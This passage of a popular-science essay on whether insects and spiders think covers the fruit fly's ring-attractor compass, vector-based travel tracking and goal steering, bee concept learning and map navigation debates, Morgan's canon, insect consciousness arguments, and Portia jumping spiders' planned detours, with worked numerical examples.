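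No part of the ring stands for a fixed direction. When two flies face the stripe, the bump may be at the top of the ring in one and at the bottom in the other. But in both flies the bump moves round the ring in step with the fly's turns, which is the kind of shared structure Craik had in mind.

Landmarks usually influence the bump more than the fly's own movements. When the researchers suddenly shifted the stripe, the bump moved to match, though sometimes only after a delay. In complete darkness, a single bump still formed and followed the fly's turns, so signals about the fly's own movement must have been guiding it. It didn't follow very small or slow turns, and its errors built up over time. When the fly stopped walking in the dark, the ring kept its last heading, sometimes for more than 30 seconds. Even if the glow faded, the bump reappeared in the right place when the fly moved again.

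### How a ring of cells holds a direction

Theorists had worked out how a ring of cells could hold a direction decades before anyone found one. They called the network a ring attractor. Each cell excites its neighbours and inhibits cells further away, so a patch of active cells sustains its own activity and suppresses the rest.

An example with made-up numbers shows how this works. Eight cells are numbered in order around a ring. Each active cell adds 2 to its own total and to each of its two neighbours' totals, and subtracts 1 from every other cell's total. A cell will be active at the next moment if its total is above zero. Suppose cells 3, 4 and 5 are active now.

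| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total when the fly is still | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Total when the fly turns | −3 | −4 | −1 | 6 | 7 | 4 | −3 | −3 |

When the fly is still, only cells 3, 4 and 5 have totals above zero, so the bump stays where it is without input from the senses. For the second row, suppose that during a turn each active cell also adds 4 to the next cell up and subtracts 4 from the next cell down. Cells 4, 5 and 6 then have totals above zero, so the bump has moved up one step, and it stays there when the turn ends.

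The fly's ring has the same components. *A unified mechanism for innate and learned visual landmark guidance* describes three types of excitatory cell and one inhibitory type. One excitatory type connects compass cells to their neighbours on each side. In *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, Turner-Evans and colleagues (2017) describe how a separate population of cells carries signals about turning that push the bump round the ring in darkness.

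*Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain* (Kim, Rouault and colleagues, 2017) describes a test of this explanation that imposed a false heading on the ring. The researchers aimed a laser at one part of the ring in tethered flies whose compass cells responded to the light. A new bump formed there and the old one disappeared. After they switched the laser off, the new bump stayed in place for several seconds or slowly drifted away. This suggests that the ring helps maintain the heading rather than just copying it from another part of the brain.

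When the researchers stimulated two places on the ring at once, they could always suppress the first bump of activity by shining a strong enough light on the second place. The ring cannot represent north and southwest at the same time, according to the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017).

Competition between cells is not enough to show that the ring is an attractor, because the most active cells could also silence the others in a simpler circuit. But in that circuit the bump should sometimes vanish and reappear somewhere distant, whereas in the flies it drifted gradually to neighbouring positions. The laser power needed to make the bump jump was also about the same whether the new position was a quarter or half of the way round the ring. This fits a ring in which excitation reaches only nearby cells and inhibition is equally strong at any distance, as in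 the example above.

The evidence is better for flies than for mammals. Mammals have similar "head direction" cells, but *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* notes that researchers have not yet been able to measure the connections between them.

However, the false heading had little effect on the fly's behaviour. The bump also rarely followed the fly's turns during tethered flight in the dark, possibly because the tether deprives the fly of normal feedback from its balance organs. Kim and colleagues therefore showed how the ring maintains a heading, but not whether the fly uses it.

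### Adding up movements

A fly does not always travel in the direction it is facing, because wind can carry it sideways. To find its way back to a place, it needs to track both directions. Lyu, Abbott and Maimon (2022), in *Building an allocentric travelling direction signal via vector computation*, found that a second bump, in a nearby structure called the fan-shaped body, tracks the direction of travel. They showed flying flies a pattern of moving dots that simulated drift in one of six directions. The difference between the positions of the two bumps matched the direction of the drift relative to the fly's head.

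The fly works out its direction of travel by adding vectors, which are quantities with a length and an angle, like arrows. A row of cells can represent a vector as a wave of activity:

activity of a cell = length × cos(cell's angle − vector's angle)

The height of the wave gives the vector's length, and the position of its peak gives the angle. To add two vectors, a circuit only has to add the two waves at each cell. For example, take one vector with a length of 3 at 0 degrees and another with a length of 4 at 90 degrees:

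| Cell's angle | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | −2.1 | −3.0 |
| Second wave | 0.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Sum | 3.0 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 0.7 | −3.0 |

The sum is another wave:

height = √(3² + 4²) = 5

angle of the peak = arctan(4 ÷ 3) ≈ 53 degrees

A person who walks 3 kilometres north and then 4 kilometres east ends up 5 kilometres from the start, about 53 degrees east of north. The fly's cells arrive at the same distance and direction without trigonometry.

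The fly adds four waves, one for each diagonal direction relative to its head: front left, front right, back left and back right. The height of each wave depends on how much the fly is moving in that direction, and the compass determines where the wave peaks. Suppose a fly is facing 30 degrees and drifting directly to its right. The front-right wave peaks at 75 degrees and the back-right wave at 165 degrees. The two waves are equally high, so their sum peaks halfway between them, at 120 degrees, which is the fly's actual direction of travel, 90 degrees to the right of its heading.

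*Neuronal calcium spikes enable vector inversion in the Drosophila brain* explains that each group of cells can signal movement in only one direction along an axis, so the fly needs a separate group for each direction. Two waves would be enough if they could have negative heights.

Lyu and colleagues used the measured heights of the four waves to predict the position of the travel bump, and their predictions closely matched its actual position. When they reduced the two forward-facing waves, the bump shifted to about 180 degrees from the heading on average, as if the fly were going backwards. The flies in this and similar tests carried several added genes and often flew badly, so the researchers excluded about 70 per cent of them. But poor flying alone would not easily explain why different changes to the waves moved the bump as the theory predicted.

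In a parallel study, *Transforming representations of movement from body- to world-centric space*, Lu, Behbahani and colleagues tested whether flies use this circuit to find their way. They put each fly in a dark, ring-shaped channel. For five minutes, whenever the fly entered a certain zone, they activated its sugar-sensing neurons with light, so that it seemed to find food there. After they stopped, the fly wandered off, but when it came back after at least one lap, it often searched back and forth around where the food had seemed to be.

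Earlier tests had shown that flies in this channel don't rely on smells or other outside cues, so they must have kept track of their own movements. When the researchers disrupted the cells that carry the forward-facing waves, the flies still searched, but often in the wrong place. Experiments have not shown the nematode returning to a patch of food after the smell and taste have gone, but the fly can do something like this, at least along a circular path.

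### Steering towards a stored goal

Flies can hold a seemingly arbitrary course for hundreds of body lengths, using a distant cue such as the sun. To stay on course, a fly must compare its heading with the direction it is trying to go. In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found cells in the fan-shaped body whose bump of activity represents this goal direction.

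Researchers separated heading from goal by suddenly rotating the scene around walking flies by 90 degrees. The heading bump moved by about 90 degrees, but the goal bump stayed where it was, and the flies then turned back to their old course. The researchers counted only trials in which the flies clearly returned to that course, because in other trials the fly might have changed its goal.

The researchers also used a laser to put the goal bump in one of two places, about half the width of the fan-shaped body apart. Flies turned to a different heading for each place, and the two headings differed by 166 degrees on average, compared with an expected difference of about 180 degrees. The goal bump can therefore set the fly's course rather than just reflect it.

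A third group of cells, called PFL3, receives both signals and sends its output to neurons involved in steering. Some of these cells connect to the left side of the brain and others to the right, and the difference between the two sides makes the fly turn. In simplified form:

turn = strength × sin(goal − heading)

If the goal is at 90 degrees and the fly is facing 60 degrees, the sine of the difference is 0.5 and the fly turns towards higher angles. If the fly is facing 120 degrees, the sine is −0.5 and it turns towards lower angles. At 90 degrees the sine is zero and the fly goes straight.

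This rule also gives zero when the fly is facing directly away from its goal, which is when it most needs to turn. *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command* (Westeinde et al., 2024) describes another group of cells that helps solve this problem. These cells are most active when the fly is facing away from its goal, and they strengthen its steering.

Mussells Pires and colleagues found that flies were worse at holding arbitrary courses when some of their PFL3 cells could not pass on signals. Earlier work had shown that flies also need their compass cells to hold such courses. The compass is an internal model in the full sense because its activity mirrors the fly's orientation and the fly uses it to guide action.

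Flies can also steer towards something they can no longer see. Neuser and colleagues (2008), in *Analysis of a spatial orientation memory in Drosophila*, let flies walk towards a dark stripe, then removed it and showed another off to the side. The flies turned towards the second stripe, but it soon vanished too, and they often turned back towards where the first had been. Seelig and Jayaraman suggest that the persistent bump may help flies remember directions when landmarks are out of sight.

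### What the brain leaves to local loops

Although a fly has a compass and stored goals, wiring maps suggest that its brain does not plan every movement and send the orders to its body. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium mapped an entire adult fly brain, but the map ended at the neck. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) maps a fly's brain together with its ventral nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord. The map covers about 160,000 neurons from one female fly, and 155 people spent three and a half years correcting errors in the automatic tracing.

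The researchers estimated how strongly each neuron could influence every other by simulating signals spreading through the connections. For most neurons that control muscles, glands and internal organs, the strongest influence came from sensors in the same part of the body. For example, moving the throat muscles changes what sensors in the throat detect, and those sensors influence the neurons that control the muscles. Longer connections link these local loops and coordinate them.

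The central complex, which contains the compass, had little influence on the neurons that control the body, and it strongly influenced only a few of the neurons running between the brain and the nerve cord. Bates and colleagues conclude that it supervises some actions, such as steering, rather than directing them all. *Organization of circuits linking descending input to motor output* found something similar in a male fly's nerve cord, where neurons from the brain seldom connected directly to motor neurons and usually acted through local circuits instead.

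The compass and the steering system also seem to influence each other. In flight, steering signals on their way to the wings may also reach the compass, which could then update its estimate of the fly's heading before the fly has finished turning.

The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes the map as a challenge to the idea that behaviour is centrally controlled. That description fits how the fly coordinates its muscles, but it fits less well how the fly chooses where to go. Influence scores fall with the number of steps between two neurons, so a region far from the muscles will tend to score low even if important choices depend on it. The goal cells are several steps from the legs, yet moving their bump of activity was enough to send a fly in nearly the opposite direction.

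The scores also don't distinguish excitation from inhibition, and Bates and colleagues stress that they are "no substitute for experiments". In the nematode, for example, the wiring diagram was a poor guide to how neurons affected one another. Still, a frog's spinal cord can aim a wipe without a brain, so it would not be surprising if a fly's brain left most of the details of movement to local circuits.

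### One direction at a time

The compass can misrepresent the fly's heading in its surroundings. In the dark, the bump can drift away from the real heading, and landmarks can then correct it. Several different cues, including a stripe, a complicated scene and the fly's own movements, can put the bump in the same place, so it is hard to argue that the bump represents any one of these cues rather than the heading itself.

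The fly also uses the same signal for several purposes. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the compass cells' output, the fly's estimate of its direction of travel was no longer tied to outside landmarks. A wrong heading should therefore cause several related mistakes, which is a good reason to say that the fly has misjudged its direction. When landmarks are in view, there is a strong case that the fly perceives which way it is facing.

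The fly also has a better claim to thought than the toad. When a worm vanishes, the toad only completes a movement it has already begun. The fly in Neuser's experiment had turned away from its original target, so it had to make a new turn towards something it could no longer see. This barely meets the definition of thought. A ship's autopilot also compares its heading with a stored course, as the fly does, so that comparison alone does not show much intelligence.

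The fly's compass represents one variable, heading, which the fly uses for one family of tasks. The ring normally shows the direction the fly is facing now, and there is no evidence that a fly uses it to simulate turns it might make later. The ring can hold only one heading at a time, and the goal cells seem to inhibit one another in a way that favours a single goal, so neither could easily hold two options for the fly to compare. *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex* notes that researchers still disagree about whether any insect combines directions and distances into a map of places.

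## Bees and the dispute over simple explanations

A honeybee's brain takes up about a cubic millimetre and has fewer than a million neurons. Yet bees pass tests that psychologists developed for monkeys and pigeons, and they may have a mental map of the landscape, which nobody has shown in fruit flies. Most of these results also have a simpler explanation. The competing explanations sometimes predict different behaviour, but in other cases the dispute is only about what to call the behaviour.

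### Same or different

In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues reported that honeybees can learn to choose whatever matches something they have just seen. *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* (Giurfa, 2021) describes the experiment. Bees flew into a Y-shaped maze to collect sugar water. At the entrance each bee passed a sample, such as a blue disc, and then chose between a blue arm and a yellow arm. The sugar was in the arm that matched the sample. The sample and the side with the sugar changed between visits, so a bee could not succeed by sticking to one colour or one side.

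After 60 trials the researchers replaced the colours with black-and-white stripes, either vertical or horizontal. The bees had not seen these stripes in the maze before, but they chose the ones that matched the sample. Bees trained on stripes did the same with colours, and the rule also carried over between smells and colours. Other bees learned the opposite rule, to choose whatever differed from the sample.

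Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues (2018), in *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network*, put the bees' success rate at about 75 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The bees got no sugar during the tests with new patterns, so they could not have learned those patterns while being tested.

Some critics attribute the matching to flower constancy, the habit of staying with one kind of flower while it is profitable. Giurfa replies that a bee stays with a flower because it has found food there, but the sample at the entrance never came with food. Flower constancy also cannot explain how bees learn to choose the pattern that differs from the sample.

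The network that Cope and colleagues built is a more serious rival. They based it on the mushroom bodies, paired structures in the insect brain important for learning. When a bee meets the same stimulus twice, certain cells there respond up to 50 per cent less the second time. In the network, a group of inhibitory cells adds up this activity and fires only if the total is high, which happens only when the pattern is new.

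Suppose a new pattern produces a total of 100 and a repeated one produces 70. The inhibitory cells fire only above 80, and training changes how strongly they hold the bee back. With made-up numbers, the signal to enter an arm is:

matching pattern: 70 − 0 = 70

different pattern, after training to choose the same: 100 − 50 = 50

different pattern, after training to choose the different: 100 − 10 = 90

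A bee trained to match enters the matching arm because 70 is more than 50, and a bee trained on the opposite rule enters the other arm because 90 is more than 70. Since only the total matters, the rule works for patterns the bee has never seen. The network learned at about the same rate as real bees, although no part of it compares the two patterns directly.

The model predicts that bees should at first favour the pattern that differs from the sample. Cope and colleagues see signs of this in the 2001 data, but Giurfa writes that early choices in some of these tasks were random. A better test would be to silence the inhibitory cells. According to the model, bees should then still learn to prefer a single colour but be unable to apply a rule to new patterns. Neither Cope and colleagues nor Giurfa reports such an experiment.

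Two findings fit the model badly. Bees remember the sample for only about five seconds, but the drop in the cells' response lasts several minutes. Bees can also match by number. After seeing two or three items at the entrance, they chose the arm with the same number, even when the items differed in colour, shape and arrangement. A different picture should activate different cells, whose response would not have dropped. The model could explain this result only if some of the cells responded to number itself.

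### Counting one item at a time

Bees may have an easier way to deal with number. In 2020 HaDi MaBouDi and colleagues filmed bumblebees that had learned to tell patterns of two items from patterns of four, or one from three. The bees flew past the items one by one rather than taking in the number at a glance. They took longer over larger numbers and very rarely inspected the same item twice.

A similar habit can simplify other tasks. *High-Speed Videography Reveals How Honeybees Can Turn a Spatial Concept Learning Task* describes honeybees that inspected the parts of a pattern in a fixed order. Suppose a bee has to choose patterns in which a cross is below another shape. If it always looks at the lower shape first, it only has to check whether that shape is a cross, and doesn't need a concept of "below".

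A bee that looks at the lower shape first does not need the concept, but a bee that flies past items one by one still has to keep track of how many it has passed, or at least of something that rises with the number, such as the time spent. Cameras can show which route a bee took to its answer, but not what it was keeping track of. An experimenter could test whether it was tracking time by spacing the items so that inspecting two took as long as inspecting four.

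### From touch to sight

Solvi, Gutierrez Al-Khudhairy and Chittka (2020), in *Bumble bees display cross-modal object recognition between visual and tactile senses*, tested whether bumblebees could recognize by touch an object they had only seen, and by sight one they had only touched. They offered bees cubes and spheres, one shape with sugar water and the other with bitter quinine. Some bees learned in the light, with a clear cover that stopped them from touching the objects. Others learned in the dark, where they could touch the objects but not see them. The researchers then swapped the conditions, and both groups spent more time at the shape that had held sugar water.

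Solvi and colleagues conclude that bees have an internal representation of shape that is not tied to one sense. In Scientific American's *Bumblebees Solve a 17th-Century Psychological Puzzle*, the zoologist Ludwig Huber offered a simpler explanation: the bees might have transferred only the difference between rounded surfaces and sharp edges, without recognising a whole object. Solvi's team accepts in Nemo's *Like Humans, Bumblebees Can Recognize Objects Through Touch* that it does not know which the bees did. The philosopher Jonathan Birch added that the bees might have learned in the nest how edges and curves look and feel.

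Testing bees with a cube and a long box would help decide between these readings. Both shapes have flat faces and sharp edges, so a bee could tell them apart only by their proportions. Solvi and colleagues used only cubes and spheres.

Results from other senses are mixed. *Bumblebees distinguish floral scent patterns* found that bumblebees that had learned a pattern of scented holes preferred the same pattern when they later saw it. But *Cross-modal transfer in visual and nonvisual cues in bumblebees* found no transfer between visual patterns and patterns of warmth, even though bees can learn both kinds. If bees do have a store of shapes, they cannot use it with every sense.

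### A map or a set of directions

A honeybee that has found good food dances on the vertical comb inside the dark hive. The angle of its waggle run gives the food's direction relative to the sun, and the duration of the run gives the distance. Bees that follow the dance fly out to look for the food. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Honey bees infer source location from the dances of returning foragers*, asked whether these recruits learn only which way and how far to fly, or also where the food is on a mental map of the area.

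Their feeder was 384 metres from the hive on a compass bearing of 60 degrees:

east of the hive = 384 × sin 60° ≈ 333 metres

north of the hive = 384 × cos 60° = 192 metres

Suppose an experimenter catches a recruit as it leaves the hive and carries it in a dark box to a place 700 metres due east. A bee with only the instruction will fly 384 metres on the same bearing and search in the wrong place. A bee with a map, which recognises where it is, can subtract its own position from the food's:

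eastward distance to fly = 333 − 700 = −367 metres

northward distance to fly = 192 − 0 = 192 metres

It should therefore head 367 metres west and 192 metres north.

Wang and colleagues released recruits at the hive and at five other places, and tracked them by radar. None of the bees had ever fed at the feeder. The displaced bees first flew roughly as the dance instructed, then began to search. More than half of each displaced group made at least one clear run towards the real feeder, compared with 82 per cent of the bees released at the hive. The feeder must have been hard to spot, since only 3 of the 47 bees released at the hive landed on it.

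The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. The researchers also released bees that did not know the area because they came from a distant hive. At one site none of these bees made a clear run towards the feeder, but at another 38 per cent did. Among displaced local bees, the share that got closer to the real feeder than to the place the instruction led to ranged from 17 to 94 per cent. The three highest figures came from sites east of the feeder. From those sites the hive and the feeder both lay to the west, so a bee drifting homewards would also have tended to approach the feeder. Wang and colleagues left out the final straight flights home and argue that memories of the way home could not have steered bees to the feeder. Release sites with the hive and the feeder in opposite directions would be a clearer test.

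The main alternative to the map is a collection of separate memories. Cruse and Wehner (2011), in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, simulated an insect that keeps a running estimate of its position relative to the nest, stores the direction and distance of each food site, and links familiar landmarks to directions of travel. It cannot combine these landmark memories with its stored food positions. The simulated insect still took a shortcut from an empty food site to a different site, a behavior many researchers had regarded as proof of a map.

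Real ants can do this too. In *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues (2024) trained ants to visit two feeders along separate channels that hid the landscape. The feeders were 4.5 and 5.7 metres from the nest, in directions 45 degrees apart. When the researchers removed the first feeder and opened a new channel running past it, 40 of 60 ants made their first turn on the side of the second feeder. Ants that knew only one feeder split almost evenly. An ant at the first feeder has an estimate of its own position, so it only has to subtract that estimate from the stored position of the second feeder.

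This explanation does not work for a bee carried in a dark box, because the bee's estimate of its position is now wrong. In Cruse and Wehner's simulation, a displaced bee flew its stored course and then searched until it happened to meet a familiar landmark. It could not set a course from there to a place it knew only from a dance. Wang and colleagues have observed real bees setting such a course, which distinguishes the two accounts, although the result needs to be repeated with better-placed release sites.

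*Waggle-dance-recruited honeybees expect landscape structures* adds to the case for a map. Wang, Mach and colleagues (2025) trained dancers to fly north along a gravel road to a feeder. They released recruits at the hive, beside a similar road elsewhere, or on grassland 185 metres from that second road. Bees released by the second road searched along it and a neighbouring road, while those released on the grass mostly searched near where they had started. The researchers infer that a recruit recalls what it knows of the land along the route indicated by the dance and expects to see it.

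Bees from a distant hive did not follow roads, and neither did recruits at another roadside site whose dancers had flown over grass, which suggests that the bees were not simply drawn to roads. However, these comparisons came from earlier experiments, and the groups in the new one were small. All 21 bees released at the hive first flew the course indicated by the dance, as did 79 per cent of those released by the second road and 57 per cent of those released on the grass, but the difference between the road and grass groups was not statistically significant.

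Even if Wang and colleagues are right, a bee might need less than a complete map. It could recognise a landmark, recall the way home from there, and add the danced direction and distance:

route to the food = route from here to the hive + route from the hive to the food

In *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024) found that walking bumblebees can store several such routes in long-term memory and recall them at a familiar place. A bee that could add these routes together would surpass Cruse and Wehner's network, and one that could do so from every landmark it knew would have much of what a map provides. Brain recordings could show how bees use these memories, but *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex* notes that researchers have not found insect cells comparable to those that represent places in the mammalian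 brain.

### Morgan's canon

People who prefer the simpler explanations often appeal to Morgan's canon. In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan wrote that we must not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could account for it. In *Building a science of animal minds*, Fitzpatrick and Goodrich trace how he arrived at this rule.

George Romanes had collected hundreds of pages of anecdotes about clever animals. In one, an orangutan untied three knots in a rope that was too short to reach a key, and the witness wrote that it had recognised the obstacle. Morgan objected that the witness had seen only the untying and had inferred the rest. In 1886 Morgan doubted that a science of animal minds was possible. He changed his mind over the following years, while experimenting on chicks and ducklings. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich argue that Morgan's canon makes sense only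 as part of his plan for an experimental science, so it gives little support to anyone who rejects a result merely because they can think of a simpler explanation.

The canon also requires ranking mental processes from lower to higher. Cope and colleagues point out that their network challenges the usual ranking, because learning "same" and "different" may need little more than ordinary associative learning does. If so, the canon gives no reason to deny that bees learn these concepts.

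Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, reject the choice between "low-level" mechanisms and cognition. Comparative psychologists usually define cognition as the use of internal representations that can stand in for absent things, but they disagree about what would show that an animal has one, and critics can nearly always think of another explanation for the evidence. The brain also has no clear line between seeing and thinking, since visual signals reach regions that researchers also connect with attention and memory. Barton and Barrett suggest studying how animals use their particular bodies and senses to control their actions, instead of searching for a separate thing called cognition.

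A simple mechanism doesn't rule out cognition, because any cognitive process needs some mechanism, and that mechanism may be simple. The fruit fly's compass is a ring of cells that a short table can imitate, yet it represents which way the fly is facing. Talk of representations can still be useful because it can lead to testable predictions. Researchers who disagreed about what a bee represents predicted different flights for a bee released in the wrong place, and radar could track the bee to test those predictions.

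### One model of the body and its surroundings

Andrew Barron, who helped to build the same-different network, also thinks that insects may have experiences. He and the philosopher Colin Klein argued for this in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016). Their argument starts with how an animal's brain is organised, whereas the argument from unlimited associative learning starts with what the animal can learn.

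They begin with vertebrates. Following the neuroscientist Björn Merker, they hold that the basic capacity for experience depends on structures in the midbrain. The midbrain combines information about the body's position, surroundings and needs, and uses it to select the next action. In their view, the cortex, the folded outer layer of the human brain, greatly enriches what people experience but does not make experience possible.

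Barron and Klein next argue that the insect brain does the same job with different parts. The central complex, which contains the compass, keeps track of the body in space, and the mushroom bodies contribute what the insect has learned. A hungry bee or ant can return to a place where it once found food, whereas a hungry nematode moves around more and follows whatever cues it meets. They conclude that insects have the organisation that supports experience in vertebrates, while nematodes and jellyfish do not.

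Several critics replied in the same journal that year. Brian Key and colleagues rejected the first step because they think human experience depends on the cortex. If they are right, an insect brain's resemblance to a midbrain proves nothing about experience. Shelley Adamo asked whether Barron and Klein had explained consciousness or merely redefined it. A delivery robot could combine its position, a scan of the street and its battery level in one model, and few people would conclude that it feels anything. Malte Schilling and Holk Cruse, who co-developed the network without a map, put more weight on whether an animal can simulate an action before performing it.

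Barron and Klein answered that they had not tried to solve the "hard problem" of why any physical process comes with experience. They argued that if the midbrain account is true of vertebrates, it should apply to insects too. This is a fair reply to the charge of redefinition, but their conclusion is only as secure as the midbrain account, which experiments on insects cannot test. The comparison between bees and nematodes is more secure because it concerns how each animal uses what it has learned.

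### Do bees have beliefs?

In *On Being Simple Minded* (2004), the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that bees have beliefs and desires, a claim that does not depend on any theory of consciousness. A belief, in his sense, is a stored piece of information that can guide different actions depending on what the animal wants. A bee that has learned where nectar is can use this information to fly there or to direct its dance, depending on its current goal. Carruthers contrasts this with certain wasps that repeat the same fixed routine each time an experimenter interrupts them.

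Some philosophers object that a creature has a concept only if it can combine that concept freely with all its others. For example, someone who can think that the cup is red and that the door is open can also think that the door is red. Bees probably cannot recombine their concepts so freely. Carruthers replies that this requirement is too strong. In his view, a bee only needs to combine some of its concepts in several ways, such as linking the same direction with nectar, water or a new nest site.

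One piece of evidence he used has not held up. James Gould had reported that bees ignored dances for food in the middle of a lake, as if they found the message implausible. In 2008 Margaret Wray and colleagues repeated the experiment with better controls and found that bees did not reject such dances. The rest of his case is unaffected, because it rests on the different uses bees make of the same information.

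Bees also meet the definition of thought more clearly than flies do, even if they have no map. A recruit leaves the hive for food it has never seen, guided by a direction and distance it got from another bee's movements in the dark. This is more than a fixed sequence of movements. The dance gives the direction relative to the sun, whose compass direction can change by more than 40 degrees in an hour, and the recruit converts it into a compass bearing using what it has learned about the sun's path. If it can also reach the food after someone moves it to another place, its representation of the food is highly stimulus-independent.

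## Jumping spiders and rats that weigh a route before taking it

An animal that plans a route must work out for itself which path leads to its goal, unlike a honeybee that follows a dance, which gets its destination from another bee. Some jumping spiders seem to do this before they set off, and in rats, researchers have recorded brain activity that corresponds to places the animal has not yet reached. Both are candidates for thought because the animal seems to represent something it is not currently sensing.

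### Depending on a stimulus

In 2018 the philosopher Jacob Beck proposed that perception depends on a stimulus and cognition does not. Xu describes two versions in *On The Boundary Between Perception and Cognition*. In the simple version, a kind of mental state is perceptual if it can be accurate only while something is stimulating the sense organs. If you shut your eyes in front of a cup, you stop seeing it, but you can still correctly believe it is there.

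Thoughts about things in view are harder to classify. Someone watching a spotted sandpiper fly away can still think "that bird is spotted" when its spots are too far away to see. The thought depends on light from the bird, which determines what "that" refers to, so the simple version seems to count it as a perception. Beck's fuller version requires *every* element of a perceptual state to have the function of depending on a stimulus. "That" has this function but "spotted" does not, so the thought is cognitive. The appeal to function also means that hallucinations can count as failures of a perceptual mechanism rather than as thoughts.

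It is less clear how recent a stimulus has to be. Xu points out that people can't see dots moving if the dots appear for only a thousandth of a second, but can if they appear for a full second. If what they see at the end of that second depends on the first dots, perception can rely on a stimulus that is already over, and any exact limit on how old the stimulus may be looks arbitrary.

If thought is defined as being about something absent, a chess player who stares at the board while choosing a move still counts as thinking, because the position she is considering is three moves ahead and not yet on the board. An animal looking at two paths could likewise be thinking about a journey it has not made.

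### Creatures that test their options

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett sorted creatures by how they solve problems. A Darwinian creature inherits its solutions. A Skinnerian creature tries things out and repeats what works. A Popperian creature tests options internally before it acts, like Craik's animal with a small-scale model in its head. A Gregorian creature also uses tools for thinking, above all language. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) applies Dennett's scheme to spiders.

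Cross and colleagues write that Popperian creatures have crossed a threshold into genuine cognition, but also that the types blur into one another and cognition lies on a continuum. These claims are compatible only if the threshold is not sharp.

An animal can also belong to more than one type. *Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders that prey on other spiders, invades its victims' webs and plucks the silk with its legs. It repeats a signal that brings the right response and otherwise tries another, which is Skinnerian behaviour. The evidence that *Portia* is also Popperian comes mainly from how it takes detours.

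### Portia's detours

*Portia fimbriata*, an araneophagic (spider-eating) jumping spider from Queensland, often can't reach a spider in a web directly, and researchers have seen it take detours of more than a metre to get to one. In *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes*, Tarsitano and Jackson (1997) tested whether it can tell in advance which path to take.

The researchers put each spider on top of a cylinder 25 centimetres high. From there it could see two routes made of bent aluminium rod, each of which began with a pole on the floor and ended at a dish. A dead spider hung above one dish, and the researchers jiggled it with a magnet until the live spider turned towards it. To reach either route, the live spider had to climb down and cross the floor, and it could not see the prey again until it was well along the correct route.

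The researchers tested 624 spiders, none with any experience of detours, in 12 arrangements. In some, the spider had to walk directly away from the prey or pass the wrong pole before reaching the right one. The arrangements formed six pairs, and the two arrangements in each pair differed only in which dish had the prey. In five pairs, the spiders' choices depended significantly on where the prey was. In the sixth, too few spiders chose either pole to give a clear result.

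In the other arrangements, many spiders chose neither pole, and most of these wandered about and left. Tarsitano and Jackson suggest that a spider sets out only when it is confident enough of the route, though a spider that had lost interest would also have left.

Some spiders also seemed to notice when they had gone wrong. Almost half of those that chose the wrong route gave up at the top of its first pole, while far fewer gave up at the same point on the correct route. The spiders could not see the prey from either pole, so they must have relied on something else. Perhaps they remembered how the correct route looked, but Tarsitano and Jackson do not know.

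Cross and Jackson (2016), in *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators*, ran a similar test with 15 species. They surrounded the tower's platform with water, which these spiders avoid, so the only dry route to the prey was along one of two walkways. The other led to pieces of dead leaf. Once the spider had left the tower, the researchers removed the prey and the leaves. Even so, 251 spiders (94 per cent) chose the correct walkway and 15 chose the wrong one.

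A later experiment tested whether *Portia africana* takes a detour only when it needs one. The walkway was about 31 centimetres long, nearly 80 times the length of the young spiders' bodies, and sometimes there was also a short causeway straight to the prey. Cross and Jackson, in *Portia’s capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary* (2019), report these choices:

| What the spider saw from the tower | Chose the walkway | Chose the direct side |
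|---|---|---|
| Prey, no causeway | 38 | 22 |
| Prey, with a causeway | 11 | 49 |

None of the 49 spiders that saw leaves instead of prey took the walkway, so the others were not just exploring.

These figures cover only spiders that had looked carefully. A trial counted only if the spider stayed on the tower for at least ten minutes, spent at least four of them looking at the relevant parts of the apparatus, and then went straight to its choice. The 2016 experiment had similar rules. These rules are reasonable for finding out what a spider can do, but they make the success rates a poor guide to what spiders usually do.

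### Could a scanning rule explain the choice?

Hill (1979), in *Orientation by Jumping Spiders of the Genus Phidippus*, offered a simpler account of detours in another group of jumping spiders. A spider that cannot go straight to its prey heads for a visible object on the way. If it always picks an object that brings it closer, it does not need to plan the whole route. But this account does not explain why *Portia* walks away from its prey and past the wrong pole. Tarsitano and Jackson also looked for a pattern in which types of route spiders would try, such as clockwise routes or ones leading away from the prey, and found none.

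A rule about where to look might work better. Suppose the spider looks at the prey, follows the rod back with its gaze until it reaches the floor, then remembers that spot and walks to it. This rule would pick the correct pole in all 12 arrangements. It could also explain why most spiders took the causeway, if the search stops at the first path that leads back to the tower. Leaves would not start a search. In 2021 Cross and Jackson reported, in *Odour priming of a mosquito-specialist predator’s vision-based detouring decisions*, that another jumping spider chooses the detour that leads to the prey it prefers. The rule could explain this too if the search begins with the more attractive prey.

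A limited plan of this kind has some support. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* quotes an account of another experiment, according to which *Portia* plans "the initial stage of its detour" by scanning. Cross and Jackson likewise think the spiders in their 2019 experiment chose where to start and then just followed the walkway.

If *Portia* uses such a rule, it doesn't need a mental model of the apparatus, because it can see the apparatus while it searches. But it still checks where a path leads before taking it. A person who solves a printed maze by tracing the path back from the exit by eye does much the same, and it would be odd to call that a reflex. After the search, the spider has to remember only one place, which it has picked because of where it leads.

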